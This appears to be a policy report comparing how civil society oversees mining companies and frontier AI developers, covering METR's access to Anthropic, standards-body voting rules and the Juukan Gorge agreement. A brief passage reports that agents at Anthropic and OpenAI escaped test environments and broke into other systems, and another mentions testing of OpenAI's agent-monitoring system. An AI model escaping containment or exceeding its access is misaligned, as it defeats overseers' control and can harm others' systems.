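| Secure money | The company is bound to pay | The company is bound to pay | The Bank paid, until it withdrew | BP paid |
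| Someone obliged to act | The company and governments must answer; a water board can set limits | The company must keep to the contract | The Bank could suspend its loans, until 2008 | BP replied, but could refuse |

All four monitors could publish, so freedom to publish cannot explain why some had more effect than others. The weaker two lacked secure access and a body that remained obliged to act. The conditions depend on one another, since access achieves little if the company picks the questions or nobody has to read the answers. Four cases are too few for a statistical test, and monitors in rich countries with strong regulators would probably have had better results under any design.

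### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has had closer access to a frontier developer than most mining monitors get to a mine. In the second half of 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This speedup matters because models that help build better models could leave governments and safety researchers less time to prepare.

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR held about 15 interviews with staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It described its access, which included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, as "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards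 Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR built the index using models from all developers, the figure for Anthropic fell to 1.4, perhaps because the company's older models had been better than their scores suggested. The published evidence therefore supports a real acceleration but leaves its size uncertain.

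Anthropic's public risk report in August had been more reassuring, describing the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version METR read was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

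The numerical difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but a reader of the public version would have thought that Anthropic had ruled out a doubling, when the private version showed that it had not. Nobody outside the company could have noticed this without seeing both versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

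On November 10, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expected models and its overall pace, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's findings were probably one cause of the statement, though Anthropic had the same data and had good reason under securities law to be careful about what it told investors. The policy is Anthropic's own, so the company also decides what crossing the threshold requires it to do.

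### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. A table lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

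Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other developers. A safety organisation should take this seriously, because a detailed account of how to improve models faster could worsen the problem METR was studying. But the same redactions protected Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which passages an editor concerned only with safety would have kept. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting to get the report at all. He also thought METR was hinting that its full case was stronger than the one it could print.

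METR's right to disclose the redactions therefore mattered a good deal. Without it, readers would not have known that METR's conclusion rested on anything beyond the benchmark data, and would have judged it by that data alone. They still have to trust METR's judgment, and METR admitted that this was not ideal.

Anthropic had more control over the questions than the company at Ekati, which could not have withdrawn a question about the caribou. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so as far as outsiders know, Anthropic was not hiding an embarrassing answer. Many charities and campaigners would still have wanted the answer, because a company's claim to put safety first is easier to test against its spending than against its mission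 statement.

METR named two pressures on itself. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, which is an ordinary remedy. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. This second problem has no remedy as long as the company can end the arrangement.

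### The British committee that asked for the full report

On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic refused on December 4. White (2026), writing for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, says the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and accepts that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

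Byrne replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he accepted that there may be grounds for withholding commercially sensitive material from the public, but pointed out that the company could show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by December 11.

Byrne has the stronger argument, because a competitor could use a secret if it were published but not if it stayed in a locked room with a few members of parliament. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks and about setting a precedent for other legislatures, but it could address both by setting conditions on who reads the report and where. METR's staff already work under similar conditions. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would replace a request with a legal demand.

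### How METR's terms have changed

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and the terms have varied a good deal:

| METR's work | What it drew on | What Anthropic could remove | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a pilot report on sabotage by AI models, October 2025 | The full report, other internal documents and interviews | Anthropic redacted its own report and asked METR to comment on the cuts | Small technical passages, which METR thought justified |
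| Review of a section on misaligned behaviour, October 2026 | Only the company's internal risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it | Nothing |
| Assessment of research speed-up, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of work, internal data and interviews | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The review with the strictest terms in the table had no redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, record that Anthropic could veto publication, that they changed none of their conclusions during its review, and that they expected different terms in future. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom. It also depends on how many secrets the evaluator could reveal, and one that spends weeks with internal data could reveal far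 more than one that sees only a finished report.

These reviews have sometimes improved Anthropic's reports before publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists nine minor and three significant problems, down from 17 and six in an earlier draft. Anthropic addressed many of the earlier problems, but METR also added new ones, so the two lists do not match exactly. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also told readers that it had shared an estimate of how much more computing went into one of the models.

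METR has also published plain criticism. In May 2026, it judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey that gave little evidence about the risk (METR, 2026). Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards, whereas a company that only wanted praise would probably have found another reviewer.

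In October, Anthropic offered METR more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, whose risk assessments METR will publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of the risk analysis.

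The most important change for outsiders is that the company can redact a report but no longer veto it, so they can see where something was removed. With a veto, the company could suppress a bad report without anyone knowing it existed. Evaluators working inside the company can also look things up instead of guessing which documents to request. The risk, familiar from other industries, is that inspectors who spend every day with a company's staff may begin to see its problems as the staff do.

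Anthropic argues that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which refuses AI companies' money, does well on ownership and financial independence. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells services built on Anthropic's models. A report that hurt Anthropic could also hurt Accenture's business, so SecureBio and Accenture warrant different standards of proof.

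Outside testers still get access to Anthropic's models only if the company agrees. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Anthropic still describes its work with the institute as a valued partnership, and it may have had good reasons for refusing, but a regulator with a right of access could have examined the model regardless of those reasons.

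### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

An evaluator who reads only what managers provide will miss what worries employees, so they are important sources. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely employees can talk.

METR had recently worked inside OpenAI, where one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR published the results on October 22. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to more of the training and testing of its most capable models, which is a traceable change in its safeguards.

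On October 9, between the testing and the publication, OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

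Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages and the policy. The two accounts may overlap, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important about safety. Any company also needs rules on sensitive information, because thieves may target an evaluator's inbox. The effect on METR's work depends on whether the three could have known in advance what they were allowed to tell it. If the rules were clear and they ignored them, other staff have little to fear, but if the rules were vague, careful employees will now tell evaluators less than the company officially permits.

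The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The communications could have this effect even if OpenAI did not intend it. An evaluator would also find the effect very hard to detect, because there is no way to count the conversations that employees decided not to have.

A written protocol would help both sides. It could list the subjects that staff may discuss with an evaluator, give them a secure way to do so, and let the evaluator interview people without a manager present. It could also require the company to tell the evaluator when it disciplines someone for talking to them. In its 2025 pilot at Anthropic, METR asked whether any employee had raised a formal alarm about the risk report or the evidence behind it. Every evaluator could ask the same question and publish whether it got an answer.

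### Whom the evaluators answer to

METR says it studies AI companies so that the public, governments and the companies themselves can make better decisions. That makes it useful to civil society, but it does not represent anyone. It has no members who can vote out its leaders, and no union, church or residents' association appoints its staff. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied having claimed to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight or accountability. Its access has grown a great deal since then, but it still has no public mandate.

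At Ekati, by contrast, Indigenous organisations appoint most of the directors, and at Stillwater the experts work for the residents. These monitors bring their communities' questions to the company, while METR brings those its own researchers consider important, mainly whether humans could lose control of advanced AI. Many people would agree that this is important, but a translators' union might care more about lost work, and a children's charity about how chatbots treat lonely teenagers.

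There is a good argument for keeping evaluators separate from interest groups. Measuring the speed of AI research takes rare skills, and a group with a public position on the answer might find it hard to be impartial, or to persuade the company that it was. People took METR's conclusions seriously partly because it was not campaigning for a particular answer. After METR published them, elected politicians could use them, as Byrne did.

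Access and representation are still separate, however. The clergy and scholars whom Anthropic met to discuss moral character belong to communities, but the company's account of those talks describes no role for them in checking its conduct. METR's staff can check a good deal but belong to no such community. A group of unions, charities and faith bodies could take part in the checking without statistical training by choosing some of an evaluator's questions, as Stillwater's residents do, or by appointing a few of the people who oversee the evaluator's work. An evaluator could also publish the questions that the company refused to answer, so that others know what to campaign for.

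### Access that a company cannot refuse

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to inspect general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to the source code. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe. Fines reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

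This provides a right of access and someone with the power to act, both of which METR lacks at Anthropic. That power may soon be tested. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems.

The law may have a gap in the area METR examined. The AI Act exempts research on models that have not reached the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the companies' internal testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the Commission could examine a model that Europeans use but might struggle to examine how an unreleased one is speeding up research in California, even though a model can matter a great deal before its release.

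The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so it may publish much less than METR does even if it sees much more. A charity can send the Commission evidence but cannot order an evaluation. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission to a serious risk, but the Commission decides what to investigate. METR has a contract to help the EU's AI Office with the technical work of assessing the risk of losing control of AI, so some of the same expertise could one day be backed by legal powers, though METR would answer to the Commission in that role.

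The United States has chosen a softer method, a voluntary accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it in September and agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord could still bring auditors into companies that have never let outsiders in for this purpose, and the public deadline makes it easy to see which companies miss it.

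But the companies choose and pay the auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before researchers changed the system there. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which are not due until January 31, 2027. Those standards have not been written yet, but a company could in theory hire the firm most likely to interpret them leniently.

The White House could fix much of this without a new law. It could have the companies pay into a common fund, have someone other than the companies assign the auditors, and ask for a public summary that lists whatever the company removed. Charities and unions that want those terms should ask for them before the contracts are signed. BP's panel at Tangguh never gained the powers it lacked at the start. In Chad, the monitors lost their powers once the oil was flowing.

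## Civil society seats on standards bodies

An auditor checks a company's conduct against a standard, so the people who write the standard decide much of what an audit can find. Several mining standards bodies give civil society groups seats on their boards. Those who hold the seats can read drafts, argue and vote, but whether their votes can affect the outcome depends on the voting rule.

### How two votes can defeat ten

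The Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance (IRMA) writes a voluntary standard for mines. It publishes how each mine it assesses performed on more than 400 requirements, according to Boulanger (2020), IRMA's director. IRMA's *Governance* lists six sectors with two board seats each: mining companies, companies that buy minerals, nonprofits, affected communities, organised labour, and investors, who joined after 2020. The directors seek consensus and vote if they cannot reach it. Two "no" votes from the same sector stop a motion and send it back for more discussion.

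Suppose the mining companies propose to relax a limit on water pollution. The two community directors vote against the motion, the other ten directors vote in favour, and it fails. Under an ordinary majority rule it would pass, even though the community directors would have the same seats, papers and chance to speak.

One "no" from labour and one from the nonprofits would not trigger the blocking rule, because they come from different sectors. The mining companies have the same veto, so they can stop a stricter limit just as communities can stop a weaker one. These vetoes favour whatever the standard already requires. Agreeing on the first version was also slow. IRMA began in 2006 and released its first full standard in 2018.

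IHRB thinks IRMA's board may be the only place where communities have as much power as mining companies, though IHRB is an IRMA partner. That power extends to the standard but not to the mines, since a company can decline an assessment. Large companies have still accepted the arrangement, and IRMA's *Board* page lists directors from Anglo American, Mercedes-Benz and Microsoft. Microsoft, which sits as a buyer of minerals, therefore already takes part in a body where two community representatives can outvote all the other directors.

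### The same objection under other rules

The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM) has no such rule, because the chief executives of its member companies govern it. Outsiders can advise them. But ICMM's members include many of the largest mining companies, so its rules reach far more mines than IRMA has assessed. After a waste dam collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil in 2019 and killed 270 people, ICMM also shared the writing of a global standard for such dams with the UN Environment Programme and an investors' group.

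ICMM and three other industry-backed schemes have since been combining their standards in the Consolidated Mining Standard Initiative (CMSI). Replying to civil society critics, CMSI proposed a board of 16, with four seats each for mining companies, mining stakeholders, value chain companies and value chain stakeholders. A motion would need 70% support, or 12 votes. If all four mining stakeholders opposed a motion, the other 12 directors could still pass it by all voting for it. CMSI also proposed a second condition for votes, which may protect the groups better than the 70% threshold alone would.

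The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) sets rules for publishing what companies pay governments for oil, gas and minerals. In each member country, representatives of government, companies and civil society oversee the work, and each side chooses its own representatives. Civil society has five of the 20 seats on the international board. A motion needs 13 votes in favour, including those of at least a third of the members from each side, so four of the five civil society members can block it.

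The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, certifies that rough diamonds have not financed rebel wars. Governments decide by consensus, so any one of them can block action over its own diamonds. Civil society and the diamond industry attend as observers and cannot block decisions.

The table shows what happens when one group opposes a motion that everyone else supports:

| Body | Votes held by the opposing group | Result |
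|---|---|---|
| IRMA (communities oppose) | 2 of 12 | Fails |
| The same board under simple majority | 2 of 12 | Passes 10–2 |
| CMSI's proposal, on the 70% threshold alone (mining stakeholders oppose) | 4 of 16 | Passes 12–4 |
| EITI's international board (civil society opposes) | 5 of 20 | Fails, despite 15 votes in favour |
| Kimberley Process (civil society opposes) | None | Passes |

CMSI's mining stakeholders would have a larger share of the seats than IRMA's communities, but they would have less power to block a motion, judging by the voting threshold alone.

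Even a well-protected vote may have little effect outside the standards body. In March 2017 the EITI's board suspended Azerbaijan, whose government had made it very hard for charities to work freely. Azerbaijan quit the next day, and international lenders went on financing its gas pipeline. The board had defended civil society's place in the process, but Azerbaijan's charities were no freer than before.

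### MSI Integrity's study of 40 bodies

Bodies that bring companies and civil society together are often called multi-stakeholder initiatives. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that grew out of a human rights clinic at Harvard, studied them for ten years and published *Not Fit-for-Purpose* in July 2020. The report compared the membership, monitoring and complaints rules of 40 international bodies that set standards for companies, in fields from palm oil and forestry to online privacy. It also drew on other research and MSI Integrity's earlier work, including a study of the EITI's national groups.

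MSI Integrity concluded that these bodies can help people learn from each other and build trust, but do not reliably detect abuses, hold companies to account or get victims a remedy. Only 13% of the 40 had people from the affected populations on their governing bodies, and those people never held a majority. Civil society seats usually went to professional organisations, such as large charities, which may understand a standard better than a farm worker does but will not suffer if it fails.

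People who run such bodies replied that the study lumped together organisations of very different quality. This objection has some force, because comparing written rules can show that workers have no vote but not whether their conditions improved. They also replied that voluntary standards were always meant to supplement the law. That is less convincing when a company cites its membership as a reason it doesn't need a law. A charity that holds a seat can then unintentionally help the company avoid regulation by lending its name.

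### The brokers' regulator that AI companies want to copy

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own standards body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded largely by their fees. FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public directors to outnumber industry directors. The board currently has 11 public members, 10 industry members and the chief executive, according to FINRA. If the chief executive sided with the industry on a simple majority vote, the public members could block a motion by voting together, but they could not pass one, because the vote would tie 11–11.

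Public members also have to be independent in practice. FINRA bars its public board members from having a material business relationship with a broker, but the board itself selects them from a committee's recommendations. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, objects to some of the board's choices, including the co-chief executive of Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, and a director of the investment firm Blackstone (Boselovic 2017). In its *FINRA Governance Review*, PIABA warns that public members who think like the industry provide "only a veneer of investor protection". EITI's national groups avoid this problem by letting civil society choose its own representatives.

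The state also supervises FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve changes to FINRA's rules, as it did in its *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Relating to the FINRA Regulation Board Composition* (2009). Waddell's *FINRA Board Rife With Conflicts* reports that PIABA's lawyers complain of "almost no oversight" by the SEC. These lawyers regularly oppose FINRA, but they may be right, because a regulator can approve every rule change and still pay little attention to how the board behaves.

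An AI body could copy FINRA's board fairly easily, but it would need the government to provide supervision like the SEC's. Fortune (2026) notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator and oversee it.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of FINRA in July 2026, to be funded by the industry and overseen by the US government. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that independent experts would hold a majority of the board, alongside members from industry, government and open-source AI. Developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The proposal lists no seats for unions, consumer groups or other civil society organisations.

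The later plan also drops the supervision. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* reports that they first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

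SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and qualifying outside auditors. *谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, describes the standards as voluntary, and nobody has announced any enforcement powers. The working group was still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself.

The companies have not published a list of directors or a voting rule. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of the candidates for senior posts. Those discussed for chief executive or chair include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation, were possible scientific advisers. Some candidates had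 not been approached. None was reported as the choice of a union, a faith body or a community group.

Barnes's position would be awkward because SAFA plans to decide who is qualified to audit AI companies, and METR might want to qualify. An adviser would also probably not have a vote.

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes SAFA as funded by the AI companies and argues that FINRA works only because the SEC backs it. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with the leading American developers, accused them of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere has a commercial interest in saying so, but companies that write the rules for their own market could make those rules expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

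In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy instead propose keeping industry money out of writing the standards, letting companies pay for shared testing tools, and reserving seats for public interest organisations and allied governments.

The protection that reserved seats give would depend on the voting rule. Suppose SAFA had 11 directors, five of them from civil society. Under simple majority, the other six could approve a weak testing standard even if all five objected. Two civil society seats would give more protection than these five if their holders could together block a motion.

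A veto would be less useful for SAFA's first standard, because there is no existing standard to protect. If civil society blocked a weak draft, the companies could carry on without a common standard, but they would have none with outside approval to show regulators, customers and the people who call them a cartel. Civil society's leverage comes mostly from that approval, and directors who accept seats before they see the voting rule give up some of that leverage.

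By early December 2026 there was no public sign that SAFA had launched or chosen a board. The three companies had meanwhile agreed to other deadlines under the White House accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments, including a review by an independent committee of each company's board, due by the end of January. None of the five gives civil society a role.

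Civil society groups can work on standards without waiting for SAFA. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited them to join companies, officials and academics in writing a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. The process aims for consensus, but companies can usually send more people to meetings than charities can.

### What leaving achieves

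Global Witness, a British campaign group, helped create the Kimberley Process by exposing how diamonds paid for wars in Africa. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebels, which excludes diamonds linked to abuses by governments. In 2008 soldiers killed about 200 people while taking control of the Marange diamond fields in Zimbabwe. In November 2011 the Kimberley Process allowed exports from Marange. Global Witness left the scheme the following month, saying that consumers still could not be sure where their diamonds came from.

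Another founding campaigner, Partnership Africa Canada, stayed and pressed for reform until December 2017. By then renamed IMPACT, it left because it thought the certificates gave buyers false confidence. The definition still had not changed, despite one group's early departure and the other's six more years of pressure. Because the groups had no vote, they could not make governments agree to a definition that might cover their own soldiers.

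The main case of a civil society group leaving an AI body is the digital rights group Access Now's resignation from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had set up the Partnership in 2016 to work with charities and academics on responsible AI. Access Now said that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen membership change the companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, but the Partnership did not support a ban.

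The Partnership has never claimed to bind its members. It presents itself as a place to work out good practice together, and by that standard Access Now wanted something the Partnership was not designed to provide. It has continued to publish guidance, including a 2023 framework for labelling and handling AI-generated media and later guidance on releasing large AI models safely. The media framework's first supporters included OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC. Supporters agreed to publish case studies of how they apply it, which gives outsiders something to check, but companies write their own case studies and following the guidance remains voluntary.

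Some of the Partnership's members had already changed course on facial recognition in response to events outside it. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition business, Amazon paused police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. Researchers and campaigners had pressed for this for years. Their public pressure probably did more than a seat could have, though some of them may have learned useful things from meetings with the companies.

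Leaving a standards body lets a group stop lending its name to decisions it opposes, explain its objections publicly and spend its staff's time elsewhere. But the group loses early access to drafts and regular contact with insiders who might help it. Its allies who stay have one fewer voice on their side, and the body may give the empty seat to a friendlier group. A large organisation such as Global Witness can still get press attention after it leaves, but a small community group may go unnoticed.

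Neither Global Witness nor Access Now could stop any decisions by leaving, but IRMA's directors can. Under IRMA's *Voting During Periods of Board Seat Vacancies* (2025), if one of a sector's two seats is empty, the remaining director can block a motion by voting "no". If both are empty, the board cannot vote until at least one is filled. If both community directors walked out, the other sectors would therefore have to find a replacement or persuade one of them to come back before the board could vote again.

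## Enforceable promises and the freedom to criticise

IRMA's community directors can stop IRMA from weakening its mining standard, but they cannot make any mine follow it. A community agreement can bind one mine, because the neighbours can sue the company if it breaks the contract. In return, the company usually asks for their support and sometimes for their silence.

### What a community agreement contains

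The money can come as a fixed sum, a share of the profits or a royalty, which is a percentage of the value of what the mine produces. A fixed sum is predictable but doesn't grow if the price of the mineral rises. A share of the profits depends on the company's own accounts, and the company may report little profit for years. A royalty is easier to check because outsiders can estimate output and look up the price.

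Other clauses limit what the company may do, and much depends on their wording. "No mining within 200 metres of the spring" leaves little to argue about. If the company promises to take "all practicable measures" to protect the spring, the outcome depends on who decides what is practicable. Monitoring clauses give the community data, site visits or paid experts, as at Stillwater, so it can check whether the company is keeping to the limits.

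Disputes usually go first to managers and community leaders, then to a mediator, and finally to an arbitrator or a court, but disputes over some promises cannot reach that final stage. Rio Tinto, one of the world's largest mining companies, made two kinds of commitment to Aboriginal groups in Western Australia's Pilbara region. A group could ask a court to enforce a "specific" commitment, but could only refer a breach of an "implementation" commitment to an independent expert for advice.

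Confidentiality clauses protect the company's commercial information and the community's privacy. They also stop the next community from learning what the last one got.

The company wants lasting consent in return. A narrow clause covers only the mine the company has described, while a wider one also covers expansions and later permits, and may commit the community not to object to any of them. Lenders like the wider clause because it removes a risk, but the community gives up its say over plans that haven't been drawn up yet.

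### Strong and weak agreements

Because so many agreements are secret, few researchers have been able to compare them. Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh had worked with Aboriginal organisations for years and got access to an unusual number. O'Faircheallaigh (2004), in *Native Title and Agreement Making in the Mining Industry*, drew on information about 73 Australian mining and pipeline projects from 1978 to 2003, with complete agreements for 46 of them and extracts for eight more. He scored several parts of each agreement separately. For environmental management, he used this scale:

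| Score | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | The community gives up rights it already had |
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The company promises the community that it will obey environmental law |
| 2 | The company will consult the community |
| 3 | The community has a right to information and independent expert advice |
| 4 | The community can propose improvements, and the company must respond |
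| 5 | The two sides make some or all decisions jointly |
| 6 | The community can act alone, within limits |

He did not treat a low score here as proof of a bad agreement, because a community might accept weaker environmental terms to gain something it wanted more.

In agreements that communities negotiated under the Native Title Act's right to negotiate, payments ranged from the equivalent of a 0.001% royalty to 0.5%. A mine producing $400 million worth of minerals a year would pay between $4,000 and $2 million a year at those rates. Some agreements under other arrangements paid more than 3%. Project size didn't explain the gaps, since some small mines paid among the highest rates.

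O'Faircheallaigh found that agreements with good payments also tended to have good terms on jobs, heritage and the environment, while weak agreements were weak in all these areas. The communities with poor agreements had apparently had little bargaining power, rather than having accepted less money in return for better protection of their land.

The law explains part of this. Agreements under the right to negotiate were generally worse for communities than those under the Northern Territory's land rights law, which includes a right to refuse. But the law cannot explain a 500-fold difference between communities negotiating under the same Act, or why some companies with no legal duty to negotiate agreed to better terms than companies that had one. For a later book, O'Faircheallaigh analysed 45 negotiations across Australia and studied four in Australia and Canada in detail. In *Explaining outcomes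 from negotiated agreements in Australia and Canada* (2021), he argues that outcomes depend mainly on political mobilisation, meaning how well Indigenous people organise and apply pressure, rather than on differences between legal regimes.

That challenges the view that a legal right is enough. But both findings can be true, because a right to refuse may improve the usual outcome while organisation determines how far a community exceeds it. Organised communities are also the most likely to win better laws, which makes the effects of law and organisation hard to separate.

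Good terms were often difficult to enforce. O'Faircheallaigh's 2004 paper summarises a review of 40 Australian and Canadian agreements. Only seven set aside any resources for carrying out the agreement, only one included penalties for breaking specific commitments, and half had no provision for a formal review. A community can still sue over a broken contract that has no penalty clause, but it may have to prove how much it lost, which is easy for a missed payment and very hard for a promise to "support" local employment.

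### Juukan Gorge

On May 24, 2020, Rio Tinto blew up two ancient rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in the Pilbara. One contained evidence of human occupation going back 46,000 years. The blast was legal, and the company had an agreement with the traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP) peoples.

The PKKP signed their agreement with Rio Tinto in March 2011. It ran to 740 pages, with a regional deed of 330 more. According to the final report of the parliamentary inquiry by the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia (2021), the agreement stopped the PKKP from opposing Rio Tinto's projects. Before they could ask the federal government to protect a site, they had to give the company 30 business days' notice and get its consent. Rio Tinto had promised to take all practicable measures to avoid sites of special significance, but the company, "acting reasonably", had the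 final say on what was practicable.

By 2013 Rio Tinto had four designs for extending its Brockman 4 iron ore mine, and three would have spared the shelters. It chose the fourth, which reached more ore, and did not show the PKKP the alternatives. Rio Tinto was also supposed to send its draft application for state permission to the PKKP's own corporation. Instead it sent the draft to the Yamatji Marlpa Aboriginal Corporation, the regional body that was then the PKKP's legal representative, which didn't pass it on. The state minister gave permission that December. The following year, archaeologists excavated about 7,000 objects from the shelters, including part of a 4,000-year-old belt of human hair, but there was no way under state law to reopen the decision.

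Heather Builth, the PKKP's heritage manager, said a mine planner assured her in October 2019 that the shelters were in no danger. Rio Tinto denies this and says the PKKP should have known its plans. On May 15, 2020, Builth learned that the blast was two days away. The company told the PKKP that it had already loaded all 382 blast holes with explosives, but it had loaded only 226 and kept loading more. It postponed the blast several times and removed seven charges, but it did this to protect three other sites that it had no permission to damage.

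On May 19 the PKKP told their lawyers to seek emergency federal protection. Rio Tinto's lawyers replied that the agreement ruled this out. Thirty business days is six weeks, but the PKKP had only nine days between learning of the planned blast and losing the shelters. "We were hamstrung," their chief executive, Carol Meredith, told the inquiry, as Ingram (2020) reports in *PKKP warned about gag clauses before Juukan Gorge blasts*.

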